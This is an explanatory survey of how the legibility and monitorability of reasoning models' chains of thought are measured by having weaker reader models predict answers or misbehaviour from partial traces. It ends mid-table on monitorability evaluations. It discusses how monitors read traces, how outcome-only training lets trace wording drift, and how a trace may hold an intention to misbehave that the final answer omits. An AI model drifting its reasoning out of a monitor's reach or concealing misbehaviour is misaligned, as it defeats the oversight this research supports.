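# Measuring the legibility of AI reasoning by how well a weaker model can predict from it

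## What the measure is and where it comes from

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and can run from a few lines to many thousands of words. Developers and safety researchers read these traces, or have other models read them, to find out how a model reached its answer and whether it was planning something harmful. This only works if the traces are legible, meaning that a reader can follow and use them.

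One way to measure legibility is to give a model's reasoning trace to a weaker model, called the reader, and ask the reader to predict the first model's final answer, its actions, or whether it misbehaved. A reader that looks for misbehaviour is usually called a monitor. If the reader predicts much better with the trace than without it, the trace contained information that the reader could use. The test needs no human raters and produces a score that developers can compare across models.

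Developers have recently had reason to want a measure of legibility. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what the leading companies disclose about their models' reasoning traces. They note that OpenAI reported a substantial drop in how well monitors can work from the traces of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their own newest models.

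### Why training leaves the wording free

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made sixteen attempts at each question. A program checked each attempt's final answer and whether its reasoning was between the right tags. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward with the group average and made the better attempts more likely. The reward did not depend on what the model wrote between the tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

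Training that rewards the final result and puts no direct pressure on the wording of the trace is outcome-only reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, show in one line why it leaves the wording free. Write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the correct answer. Training raises the probability π that the model gives the correct answer, and this probability is a sum over every trace the model might write:

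π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) · π(z | x), summed over all traces z

Changing the traces doesn't affect the reward if the total stays the same, so a model could shift into a private idiom without losing reward as long as it still reached the right answers. Sullivan and Koller prove that under outcome-only reward there is no upper limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, does set a finite limit. Language that has drifted can still look like plain English. In one of their examples, a small model working on a sum about dog grooming refers to the cost of the dog when it should refer to the cost of the grooming, which will mislead a reader who takes the words literally.

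The effect was milder in practice than the theorem allows. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, and reinforcement learning made the traces of two of them, Llama and Gemma, harder for other models to follow than supervised fine-tuning did. It made almost no difference for the third, Qwen, where about two thirds of the improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. But their definition of drift includes changes in the answers as well as the traces, so this proof doesn't show that better models must write worse traces.

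Evidence from larger models also points to reinforcement learning as a cause of illegible reasoning. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words in their traces, then gave perfectly coherent final answers. Jose reports in a post on the same work that DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made both R1 models, almost never writes illegible text. DeepSeek-AI made the finished R1's traces more readable by adding a reward for keeping to the language of the task, though this slightly reduced performance.

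Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from most of the large AI companies, point out that a model's final outputs are under pressure to look helpful and harmless, while its trace is under no such direct pressure. A trace may therefore contain an intention to misbehave that the final answer would leave out. The same freedom lets the trace's wording drift, but pushing too hard for legibility could remove the information that makes the trace worth reading.

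### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Three properties of a trace are easy to confuse. Legibility is how well a reader can follow and use the trace. Faithfulness is whether the trace describes the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can predict a given property of the model's behaviour from what it observes.

An experiment by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, shows how legibility, faithfulness and monitorability can differ. They asked models, on separate occasions, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. Each of these arguments is perfectly legible but very probably unfaithful. The model argued just as readily for the opposite conclusion, so something other than the argument,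 perhaps a leaning towards "yes", must have determined the answer. How monitorable the argument is depends on what the reader wants to know. The answer is easy to predict because the argument leads straight to it, but the argument contains no sign of the leaning.

Strictly, a weaker reader's score measures monitorability, because it involves one particular reader and one particular thing to predict. It is also evidence of legibility, since a reader that cannot follow a trace will usually fail to predict from it, but it is poor evidence of faithfulness. Legibility and monitorability can also diverge in practice. In a disclosure quoted by Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon's traces legible but says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

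Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that faithfulness can't yet be measured directly, because nobody can interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Researchers can instead probe a trace from outside. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models many times from each point in their own traces and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice in almost the same words. The first check didn't change its chance of reaching its eventual answer, but during the second it found a sign error, which raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Other models that read the traces were poor at identifying which steps had mattered, so a reader can follow every line of a trace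 without knowing which ones affected the answer.

### The gain over no trace

The measure itself is a subtraction:

gain = reader's score with the trace − reader's score without the trace

Suppose a model has answered 200 multiple-choice questions. The reader first predicts the model's answers from the questions alone and gets 60 right, or 30%, which is the no-trace baseline. It then predicts them from the questions and the traces together and gets 150 right, or 75%, a gain of 45 percentage points. The largest possible gain from 30% is 70 points, so the traces produced 45/70, or 0.64, of the possible gain.

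A prediction is right when it matches what the model did. If the model answered B and the correct answer was C, B is the right prediction.

The second figure, the share of the possible gain, helps when baselines differ. A rise from 90% to 95% is only five points, but it is half of the possible gain. The share becomes noisier as the baseline nears 100%. With a baseline of 95%, one point of sampling error in the score with the trace changes the share by 0.2, so it is sensible to report both figures and the baseline.

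The baseline is needed because a language model can score well without any explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories), with and without explanations of how the classifier worked. They balanced the test items so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A language model that always gave the correct category would therefore score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, language models given only the task and the names of the categories scored above 0.7, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

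Adding explanations changed the scores only a little, and the quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods averaged 0.712, a score that could suggest, if seen alone, that either explanation was useful.

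### Why the reader is weaker

Poché and colleagues suspect that their readers were mostly solving the classification task themselves. A strong reader of reasoning traces can also work out the answer itself. Subtracting the reader's accuracy from the question alone keeps the trace from getting credit for this. But if the reader already predicts 95% of answers from the question alone, even the clearest trace can add at most five percentage points.

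A strong reader can also fill gaps in the trace it reads. If the trace skips a hard step, the reader can work out that step and still predict the answer, so the trace scores well for reasoning that the reader supplied. The no-trace baseline does not correct for this, because the reader may need the rest of the trace to work out the missing step. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) raises this concern about traces that are coherent line by line but omit steps only a strong model can fill in. A weaker reader can supply less of the reasoning itself, so more of its gain has to come from the text.

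Using a weaker model is also practical, because monitors have to read a great deal of text and small models are cheap to run. Korbak and colleagues observe that most early work on monitoring simply prompted less capable models. For the most capable model of its day, there is no stronger model to read its reasoning. A copy or sibling of the model may not be a good substitute. When Sullivan and Koller trained the same Llama or Gemma model several times by reinforcement learning, the resulting versions seemed to diverge, and they followed one another's traces less well than versions trained on written examples did.

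People, too, will often be weaker than the model whose reasoning they read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that a small model could check, and people working under time limits also became more accurate at checking them. This is some reason to hope that what is easy for a small model is also easy for a person, at least on tasks like those in the study.

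A weak reader can fail for reasons unrelated to the trace. Three of the four models that Poché and colleagues used as readers showed small gains from explanations. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern, and they suspect that its limited ability was part of the cause. A low gain may mean that the trace is bad or that the reader is too weak to use it, and we can't tell which from the gain alone. The measure therefore depends heavily on the strength gap, the difference in ability between the model that wrote the trace and the model that reads it.

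### From simulatability to leakage

The idea of testing an explanation by prediction is older than reasoning models. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers judged whether a system was interpretable largely on a "you'll know it when you see it" basis. The experiments they proposed instead included forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs this way.

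Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned the proposal into a controlled experiment. Their participants, 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics, studied examples of a model's behaviour and predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again. The gain comes directly from this experiment's measure, the difference in accuracy between the two rounds.

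Across five methods and more than 2,100 responses, the explanations rarely had a clear benefit. The largest came from LIME, which lists the features that pushed the output one way or the other. On tables of personal data, it raised accuracy by about 11 points from an average baseline of 71%. Participants also rated the quality of the explanations, but their ratings did not appear to predict which explanations helped. This is perhaps the best argument for scoring predictions rather than asking people whether a text seems clear.

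Hase and Bansal avoided asking people to predict cases whose explanations they had already seen, because many explanations give the output away. This is still a concern in tests with people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants see an explanation of the case they must predict, but the experimenters hide the AI's decision so that participants can't copy it.

Hiding the answer is much harder with reasoning traces, because the trace comes from the question whose answer the reader has to predict, and it commonly ends by stating that answer. The reader can then copy the answer without following any of the reasoning, a problem called answer leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) met the same problem with written explanations in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, where they used a language model as the reader. They counted an explanation as leaking if the reader could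 predict the output from it alone, without the question. To correct for leakage, they averaged the gain separately over the leaking items and the rest, then took the unweighted mean of the two averages.

The correction can change a result substantially. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and have an average gain of 50 points, while the other 20 average 10 points. The overall average is 42 points, but the leakage-adjusted score is 30 because it weights the two groups equally.

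Hase and colleagues think an explanation can leak the answer and still be good. They estimate that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Such high rates make the correction harder to apply to traces, because if nearly every trace states its answer, half of the adjusted score depends on the few that don't. This is one reason later work, such as the "transfer utility" of Roytburg and colleagues, gives readers only the first part of a trace.

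Leakage can distort rankings too. Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" so that readers couldn't answer from general knowledge. They then added a dummy explanation that only named the category, and it beat every genuine method of the same type.

### Usable information

The measure's other source is theoretical. Claude Shannon's classical information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with this using the example of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the code, but they are worthless to anyone who cannot break it.

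Their remedy is to make information relative to an observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Let Hᵥ(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y after seeing X, where the surprise at an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave it. Let Hᵥ(Y) be the same quantity when the observer sees nothing. The usable information that X provides about Y is then

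Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

In words, it is how much the observer's best predictions of Y improve once X is available. For a trace, we want to measure what it adds beyond the question. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) sets out the general form of a conditional version that does this. It compares the reader's surprise at the answer given only the question with its surprise given both the question and the trace. The difference is the gain from the earlier formula, measured in bits instead of percentage points. If the reader gives the model's actual answer a probability of 1/4 from the question alone and 1/2 with the trace, its surprise falls from two bits to one, so the trace adds one bit.

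Legibility has to be relative to a reader because usable information is. Translating a trace from a private idiom into plain English adds no facts, but it can increase the information a reader can use. Shannon's information can never increase in this way. A stronger reader does not always show a larger gain. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging V never raises either term of the subtraction, but the difference between them can still grow or shrink. A reader gains nothing from a trace if it can already predict every answer from the question, or if it cannot decode the trace at all.

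Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is never negative on average, assuming that the observer can always ignore what it sees. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for a single item can still be negative, when the observer would have predicted better by ignoring the input. In a real test, the average can be negative too, because a prompted language model is not guaranteed to ignore a confusing trace. An evaluator should not round a negative average up to zero, because it is evidence about the trace or the reader.

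### Many meanings of "legibility"

None of this settles what the word should mean, and researchers have used it inconsistently. Roytburg and colleagues give a short survey. It includes a study with human raters by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, who speak of interpretability but mean something close. With Roytburg and colleagues' own definition added, the list runs:

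| Work | What makes a text legible | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | It is clear and easy to check | A small model trained to verify solutions |
| Emmons and colleagues | A person can read and follow it | A capable model with a scoring rubric |
| Jose | It is free of meaningless text | A model acting as judge |
| Bhambri and colleagues | People find it predictable, comprehensible and faithful | Human raters |
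| Roytburg and colleagues | It sets out the model's steps thoroughly and precisely | Weaker models that try to finish the task from part of it |

These five methods do not all measure the same thing, as results for DeepSeek-R1 show. Emmons and colleagues scored its traces 99.2% for legibility on hard problems it had solved, but Jose found that it often wrote nonsense. Bhambri and colleagues compared R1's traces with summaries of them, after-the-fact explanations and algorithm-generated traces. People rated R1's own traces the least interpretable of the four, though these were the most useful for training another model. Roytburg and colleagues compared twelve models by how much their unfinished traces helped weaker readers, and R1 came third.

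The results disagree partly because the tasks differed and because Emmons and colleagues scored only correct answers. The company hosting the model may also have made a difference. Jose's average illegibility score for R1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 4.30, with 29.4% of traces above 7. The research note *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports a rerun of the same code through a different hosting company, with an average of 2.30 and no trace above 5.

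## Predicting the final answer from part of the trace

The simplest prediction to ask for is the model's final answer, but a complete trace makes this too easy. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces from three open models to four weaker ones. The weaker models could solve between 16% and 46% of a set of AIME problems on their own. With complete traces, their accuracy was on average within 0.2 percentage points of that of the models that wrote the traces. If all the weaker models can match the stronger ones, the score can't distinguish clear traces from obscure ones.

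The end of a trace reveals the most about the final answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), a judge model tried to recover the answer from pieces of correct maths traces. The last 5% of a trace by QwQ-32B was always enough. When the judge saw the beginning instead, it needed at least half of the trace to get 75–85% of answers right. Researchers therefore remove the end of the trace before asking the reader to predict the answer.

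### The procedure

1. Run the model on a set of questions. Keep each trace and its final answer, and note whether the answer was correct.
2. Cut each trace at several points, for example after every tenth of its length. The part before a cut is a prefix.
3. Give the reader a prefix, with or without the question.
4. Make the reader answer at once, or let it continue the reasoning first. If it still gives no usable answer, add a phrase such as "The answer is" and have it complete the sentence.
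5. Mark the reader's answer against the model's own answer or against the correct one. Plot the share it gets right against the share of the trace it saw. A cut at 0% gives the no-trace baseline.

Steps 2 to 5 each involve a choice that changes what the score measures.

### Keeping the answer out of sight

Cutting a trace by length can leave the answer in, because models often reach an answer early and spend the rest of the trace checking it. In correct traces that Roytburg and colleagues collected from twelve models, the answer typically first appeared 87–89% of the way through. But in 10–16% of traces, depending on the test, it appeared before the halfway point.

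One way to avoid giving away the answer is to discard every prefix of the trace that states it. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) instead kept the whole trace and had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer. Deletion is the weaker control, because if a trace has reached "12 + 4 =", removing the 16 still leaves the reader one trivial step from the answer.

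### Showing or hiding the question

When the reader sees the question, its own ability affects the score. Cheng and colleagues found this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that draw heavily on factual knowledge. Their readers' scores differed clearly before they saw any of the trace, and their ranking changed little until near the end. On AIME, where knowledge alone helps very little, the readers scored nearly the same as one another at each point in the trace.

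Hiding the question removes this problem, because the reader can then get the answer only from the trace or by a lucky guess. It also penalises traces that rely on the question for context. A step such as "So she pays twice that" is clear only to someone who has read the question. A monitor would normally see the task, so hiding the question also makes the test less realistic.

Hase and colleagues treated predicting the output without the question as a sign of leakage. A test that hides the question counts it as legibility instead, which is reasonable only if cutting the trace has removed the answer, so that the reader must follow the reasoning to reach it.

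### Answering at once or reasoning on

Cheng and colleagues compared readers that had to answer at once with readers that could continue the reasoning first. On AIME, when readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning, 88.1% came before that point.

Forcing the reader to answer immediately measures what it can extract from the text, which on hard maths is close to measuring whether the text already contains the answer. Letting the reader continue the reasoning measures whether the unfinished trace is a useful start, though the result also partly reflects the reader's own work. Cheng and colleagues examined 494 prefixes that helped a reader solve an AIME problem before the answer appeared in the trace. About half mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a way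 to split the problem into cases. Nearly all the others supplied concrete intermediate results.

The balance depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, even readers that had to answer at once had 64.4% of their first successes before the answer appeared in the trace, probably because they already knew much of the material. ZebraLogic puzzles have answers with many parts, such as who lives in which house. On average, the trace had given 83% of the parts when readers that had to answer at once first got a puzzle right, compared with 38% for readers that could continue.

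Weaker models reach the right answer more often when they are given more of the trace to continue. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), a Gemma model with one billion parameters continued maths reasoning begun by a Gemma model with four billion. It reached the right answer 42% of the time when it started a quarter of the way through and 55% of the time when it started three quarters of the way.

### The model's answer or the correct one

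When the model is right, predicting its answer and predicting the correct answer are the same task. Suppose the model makes a mistake and answers 240 when the correct answer is 260. A reader that follows the trace, including the mistake, will predict 240, which counts as a success if the target is the model's answer and a failure if the target is the correct one. A reader that spots the mistake, or ignores the trace and solves the problem itself, will predict 260 and be scored the opposite way.

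To measure legibility, it is better to score the weaker model's predictions against the stronger model's own answer than against the correct one. Scoring against the correct answer also rewards the weaker model for getting the problem right when the trace goes wrong. Some researchers avoid this conflict by keeping only traces that led to correct answers, but this excludes the stronger model's mistakes, which are often what an overseer most wants to understand.

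The choice of score can change a study's conclusion. Pal and colleagues gave the same trace to five models and measured how often the models were right and how often they agreed with one another. Agreement among readers isn't quite the same as agreement with the writer, but it also increases when readers follow the trace, whether or not the trace is right. The team trained a small DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning on medical calculations and compared its traces before and after training. Agreement among the readers rose from 0.11 to 0.39, while their average accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.29. The traces had become much easier to follow as measured by agreement, but not as measured by accuracy.

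### Guessing where a maths trace is going

Sullivan and Koller chose the strict options, so their readers didn't see the question and had to predict the model's own answer. They wanted to know whether the drift their theorems permit under reinforcement learning happens in practice. They started with Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, three small base models trained only to predict general text. They trained each on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, five times by reinforcement learning and five times by supervised fine-tuning, for thirty runs in all.

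For each of 128 held-out problems, they cut the trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. The readers were three small instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. They told each reader that the trace stopped before its answer, asked for the number the trace was leading to, and let the reader reason briefly first. At the 0% cut, readers saw neither the question nor the trace, so their score there measures how often they guess correctly by chance.

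The two training methods produced models of different ability. Average accuracy was 23% with reinforcement learning and 32% with fine-tuning for Llama, 12% and 24% for Gemma, and 79% and 63% for Qwen. A model that is worse at maths might write more confusing traces for that reason alone. Sullivan and Koller therefore compared the best version from each run and, separately, versions chosen to have nearly the same accuracy under both methods.

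At each cut, they subtracted the readers' score on the fine-tuned model's traces from their score on the reinforcement-learning model's traces. They summarised these differences as the area under the resulting curve, where a negative area means the reinforcement-learning traces were harder to read. They also ran a self-reading variant, in which the readers were the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method.

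| Readers | Versions compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three instruction-following models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Three instruction-following models | Similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Other runs of the same model | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Other runs of the same model | Similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller draw 95% confidence intervals on their curves but give none for these areas, and they don't state the units of the horizontal axis. If the axis ran from 0 to 0.9, Qwen's +0.56 would require an average gap of 62 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the early cuts give readers almost nothing to predict from. If each step between cuts counts as one unit, Llama's −0.24 is an average gap of about three points. The second interpretation seems more likely, and under it the effect is consistent but small.

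The self-reading results need careful interpretation because the readers change along with the traces. In the comparison of best versions, for all three families, the method that produced more accurate models also produced models that read one another better. These models may read one another better simply because they are better at maths. The comparison at similar accuracy largely addresses this concern, since the differences stay in the same direction and remain fairly large.

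Leakage could also affect the results, since Sullivan and Koller cut traces by length without checking whether the answer had already appeared. In one of their example traces, a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning works out that some shoes cost $360 and then adds a sentence repeating the figure. A cut at 90% probably keeps the first $360. The fine-tuned model's trace for the same problem is two short lines and states the figure once, at the end. If these examples are typical, leakage made the answer easier to predict from the reinforcement-learning traces, and the true gap is wider than the measured one.

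They checked that the models were using their traces by replacing a trace with one of similar length from a different problem. The probability of the model's original answer fell significantly in every run they report. The average fall was above 0.8 for every Qwen run but only 0.05 for one Gemma run.

Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, whereas Pal and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that readers agreed more afterwards, so both findings can be true. Sullivan and Koller's readers were about as large as the models they read, or somewhat smaller, so their experiment provides evidence about training methods but little about how well a much weaker model can read a stronger one's reasoning.

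### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues instead show their readers the question, let them continue the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and give them credit for reaching the correct answer. The main analysis uses only traces that led to correct answers, so the correct answer is also the answer the original model gave.

The dataset contains 84,396 traces, one from each of twelve open models on each of 7,033 problems from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (logic questions from the American law school admission test). It excludes the leading closed models because their developers show users only summaries of the traces. The main readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Each reader received the trace up to a cut point, presented as the reader's own writing, with a new cut point every three sentences.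 The twelve models ranked in much the same order with either reader.

Let μ(x) be the share of a model's traces from which the reader answers correctly after seeing the first x%. Roytburg and colleagues group the cuts into a set X of 50 bins, each covering 2% of the trace. First-order transfer utility is the average height of the curve:

first-order = (1 / |X|) · Σ μ(x), summed over the bins x in X

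Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the successes are spread. Let h(x) be the share of traces for which the reader's first correct answer comes in bin x, ignoring traces from which it never succeeds. Then

second-order = − Σ h(x) · log h(x) / log |X|

This score is the entropy of the first successes, scaled from 0, when they all fall in one bin, to 1, when they are spread evenly across all bins. Roytburg and colleagues added it to catch models that put the answer in the first step or leave the crucial logic until the last step. They average both scores over the readers.

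A small case with four traces and five bins shows the arithmetic. A 1 means that the reader answered correctly.

| Share of trace shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| μ(x) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The first-order score is (0 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 1) / 5 = 0.50. The first successes fall in four different bins, a quarter in each, so the second-order score is log 4 / log 5 = 0.86. If a second model's four traces all became solvable at 60%, its first-order score would be higher, at 0.60, but its second-order score would be 0 because all the first successes would fall in the same bin.

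### Are the best models the least legible?

In an abstract presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Roytburg and colleagues report that traces from the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. The scores below are percentages, and the models are ordered by average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | First-order, MATH | First-order, GPQA | First-order, LSAT | First-order rank | Second-order rank |
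|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 34.7 | 50.3 | 44.1 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 35.9 | 50.9 | 44.0 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 52.6 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68 | 40.6 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 41.6 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 6 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 34.2 | 50.5 | 40.6 | 12 | 3 |
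| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 57.7 | 67.4 | 55.9 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 43.0 | 56.0 | 44.9 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 44.6 | 8 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 50.3 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 39.1 | 50.1 | 46.0 | 7 | 2 |

The four most accurate models have an average rank of 6 on first-order transfer utility, and so do the four least accurate. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks 11th of 12, but Kimi-K2, third in accuracy, ranks first, and DeepSeek-R1, fourth in accuracy, ranks third.

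Roytburg and colleagues' main statistical support for their headline claim is a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer utility. It pools 36 results, from twelve models on three tests. Average accuracy was highest and average transfer lowest on MATH, and the reverse was true on GPQA. These differences between tests would make the pooled correlation negative even if accuracy and transfer were unrelated within each test. The correlations within individual tests, calculated from the published scores, are about −0.25 on MATH, −0.14 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With only twelve models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

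The 95% interval around −0.39 runs from −0.42 to −0.36. It comes from resampling traces, so it doesn't reflect how much the result depends on these particular twelve models.

On this evidence, GPT-OSS-120B is very accurate, but its traces are hard for weak models to use. There isn't good evidence that greater accuracy generally makes traces less legible.

### The missing baseline

Roytburg and colleagues measure transfer utility as the reader's score with the trace. They exclude the cut at zero, where the reader has only the question, and don't subtract a no-trace baseline. Without a trace, the two readers get about 21% on MATH, 25–27% on GPQA and 20% on the LSAT. Subtracting 21 points on MATH would leave a gain of roughly 39 points from Kimi-K2's traces and 13 from Magistral-Small's, so Kimi-K2's traces would look three times as useful, instead of less than twice.

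If every model faced the same problems, the subtraction would lower each model's score by the same amount and wouldn't change the ranking. It is unclear whether they did. Roytburg and colleagues write that they used only problems that all the large models had solved, but their formula averages over each model's own correct traces. Their leakage analysis covers 63,531 correct traces, three times as many as they could have collected from the 1,761 problems that all twelve models solved.

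If each model's score is computed only on the problems it solved, weaker models have an advantage. OpenReasoning-32B solved only 29% of GPQA and has the highest transfer score there. The questions it solved were probably easier ones, which a weak reader is more likely to get right with any trace, or with no trace at all. Computing a separate baseline for each model's solved problems would remove much of this advantage.

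### Long traces and early answers

Trace length explains the ranking better than accuracy does. Its correlation with first-order transfer utility is +0.68 when the tests are pooled, +0.83 on both MATH and GPQA, and +0.69 on the LSAT. Length also helps explain the part of the headline finding about efficient models. Magistral-Small writes some of the shortest traces and ranks last, but Gemma-3-12B writes the shortest of all and ranks seventh.

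Part of the reason may be that the test shows readers a percentage of each trace rather than a fixed amount of text. OpenReasoning-32B's traces average 5,716 tokens and Gemma-3-12B's average 686, so 20% of a typical OpenReasoning trace is longer than an entire typical Gemma trace. Cutting GPQA traces by their share of tokens instead of sentences gave a similar ranking, but readers still saw more text from longer traces. Giving readers the first 500 tokens of every trace would be a fairer comparison.

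Roytburg and colleagues also removed the part of the score that length could predict and compared the new ranking with the old. The pooled correlation was 0.73, which they take as evidence that transfer utility captures more than length. The rankings agreed well on the LSAT (0.80) but much less on MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44).

Trace length also affects accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues stopped each model after 8,192 tokens, and OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA, so it probably hit the limit on many questions. Such a limit lowers the accuracy of models that write long traces, which are also the models that do well on transfer. The second-order score has a correlation of −0.91 with trace length, so it adds little information beyond length itself.

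The other possible explanation is answer leakage. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues recomputed the first-order score using only prefixes in which their detectors found no statement of the correct answer. With scores averaged across the three tests, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.84. The correlations for the individual tests were 0.87 on MATH, 0.92 on the LSAT and 0.61 on GPQA.

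That is good agreement overall, but Kimi-K2 fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT. Much of its lead seems to have come from stating the answer early. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because discarding prefixes once the answer appears leaves fewer of the problems that Kimi-K2 solved quickly, which are probably the easy ones. The detectors also make mistakes, most often on the LSAT.

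OpenReasoning-32B came first on every test, and DeepSeek-R1 was always in the top three. GPT-OSS-120B came last on MATH and GPQA and eighth on the LSAT. So DeepSeek-R1 is the strongest counterexample to the headline, and GPT-OSS-120B's poor result doesn't depend on leakage.

### When the trace is wrong

Roytburg and colleagues then ran the test on traces that had led to wrong answers, still scoring readers against the correct answer. They reasoned that if some models score well because their answers are easy to copy, those models should mislead readers most when they are wrong, and the ranking should reverse. Readers' scores fell by 33 points on average, but the ranking did not reverse. The rankings on correct and incorrect traces correlated at 0.78 on MATH, 0.81 on GPQA and 0.64 on the LSAT.

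This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the models failed on different problems. GPT-OSS-120B got only 4% of MATH wrong, presumably the hardest problems, while QwQ-32B got 60% wrong, which must include many much easier ones. QwQ-32B also had the highest score on incorrect MATH traces, 27.6% compared with 10.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. A reader that ignored the traces could have produced the same pattern. Scoring readers against each model's own wrong answer would test copying directly, since a reader that solved the problem itself would get no credit.

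## Predicting actions and misbehaviour: where the correct labels come from

When a reader predicts a model's final answer, the evaluator can get the correct label by looking up what the model answered. Labels for other targets are harder to get. To score a monitor that looks for cheating, or for the influence of a hint, the evaluator has to know whether the model cheated or whether the hint influenced it, and has to establish this without relying on the trace, since the trace is what is being tested.

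OpenAI tests its models with a suite of such tasks. A model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the evaluators compare the monitor's answer with labels from a separate grader. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of target, which OpenAI calls intervention, process and outcome-property. Guan, Wang and colleagues released scoring code and most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

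| Target | Question for the monitor | Source of the correct label | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence (intervention) | Did a change to the prompt affect the answer? | Many answers with the change, compared with many without it | Labels for single answers |
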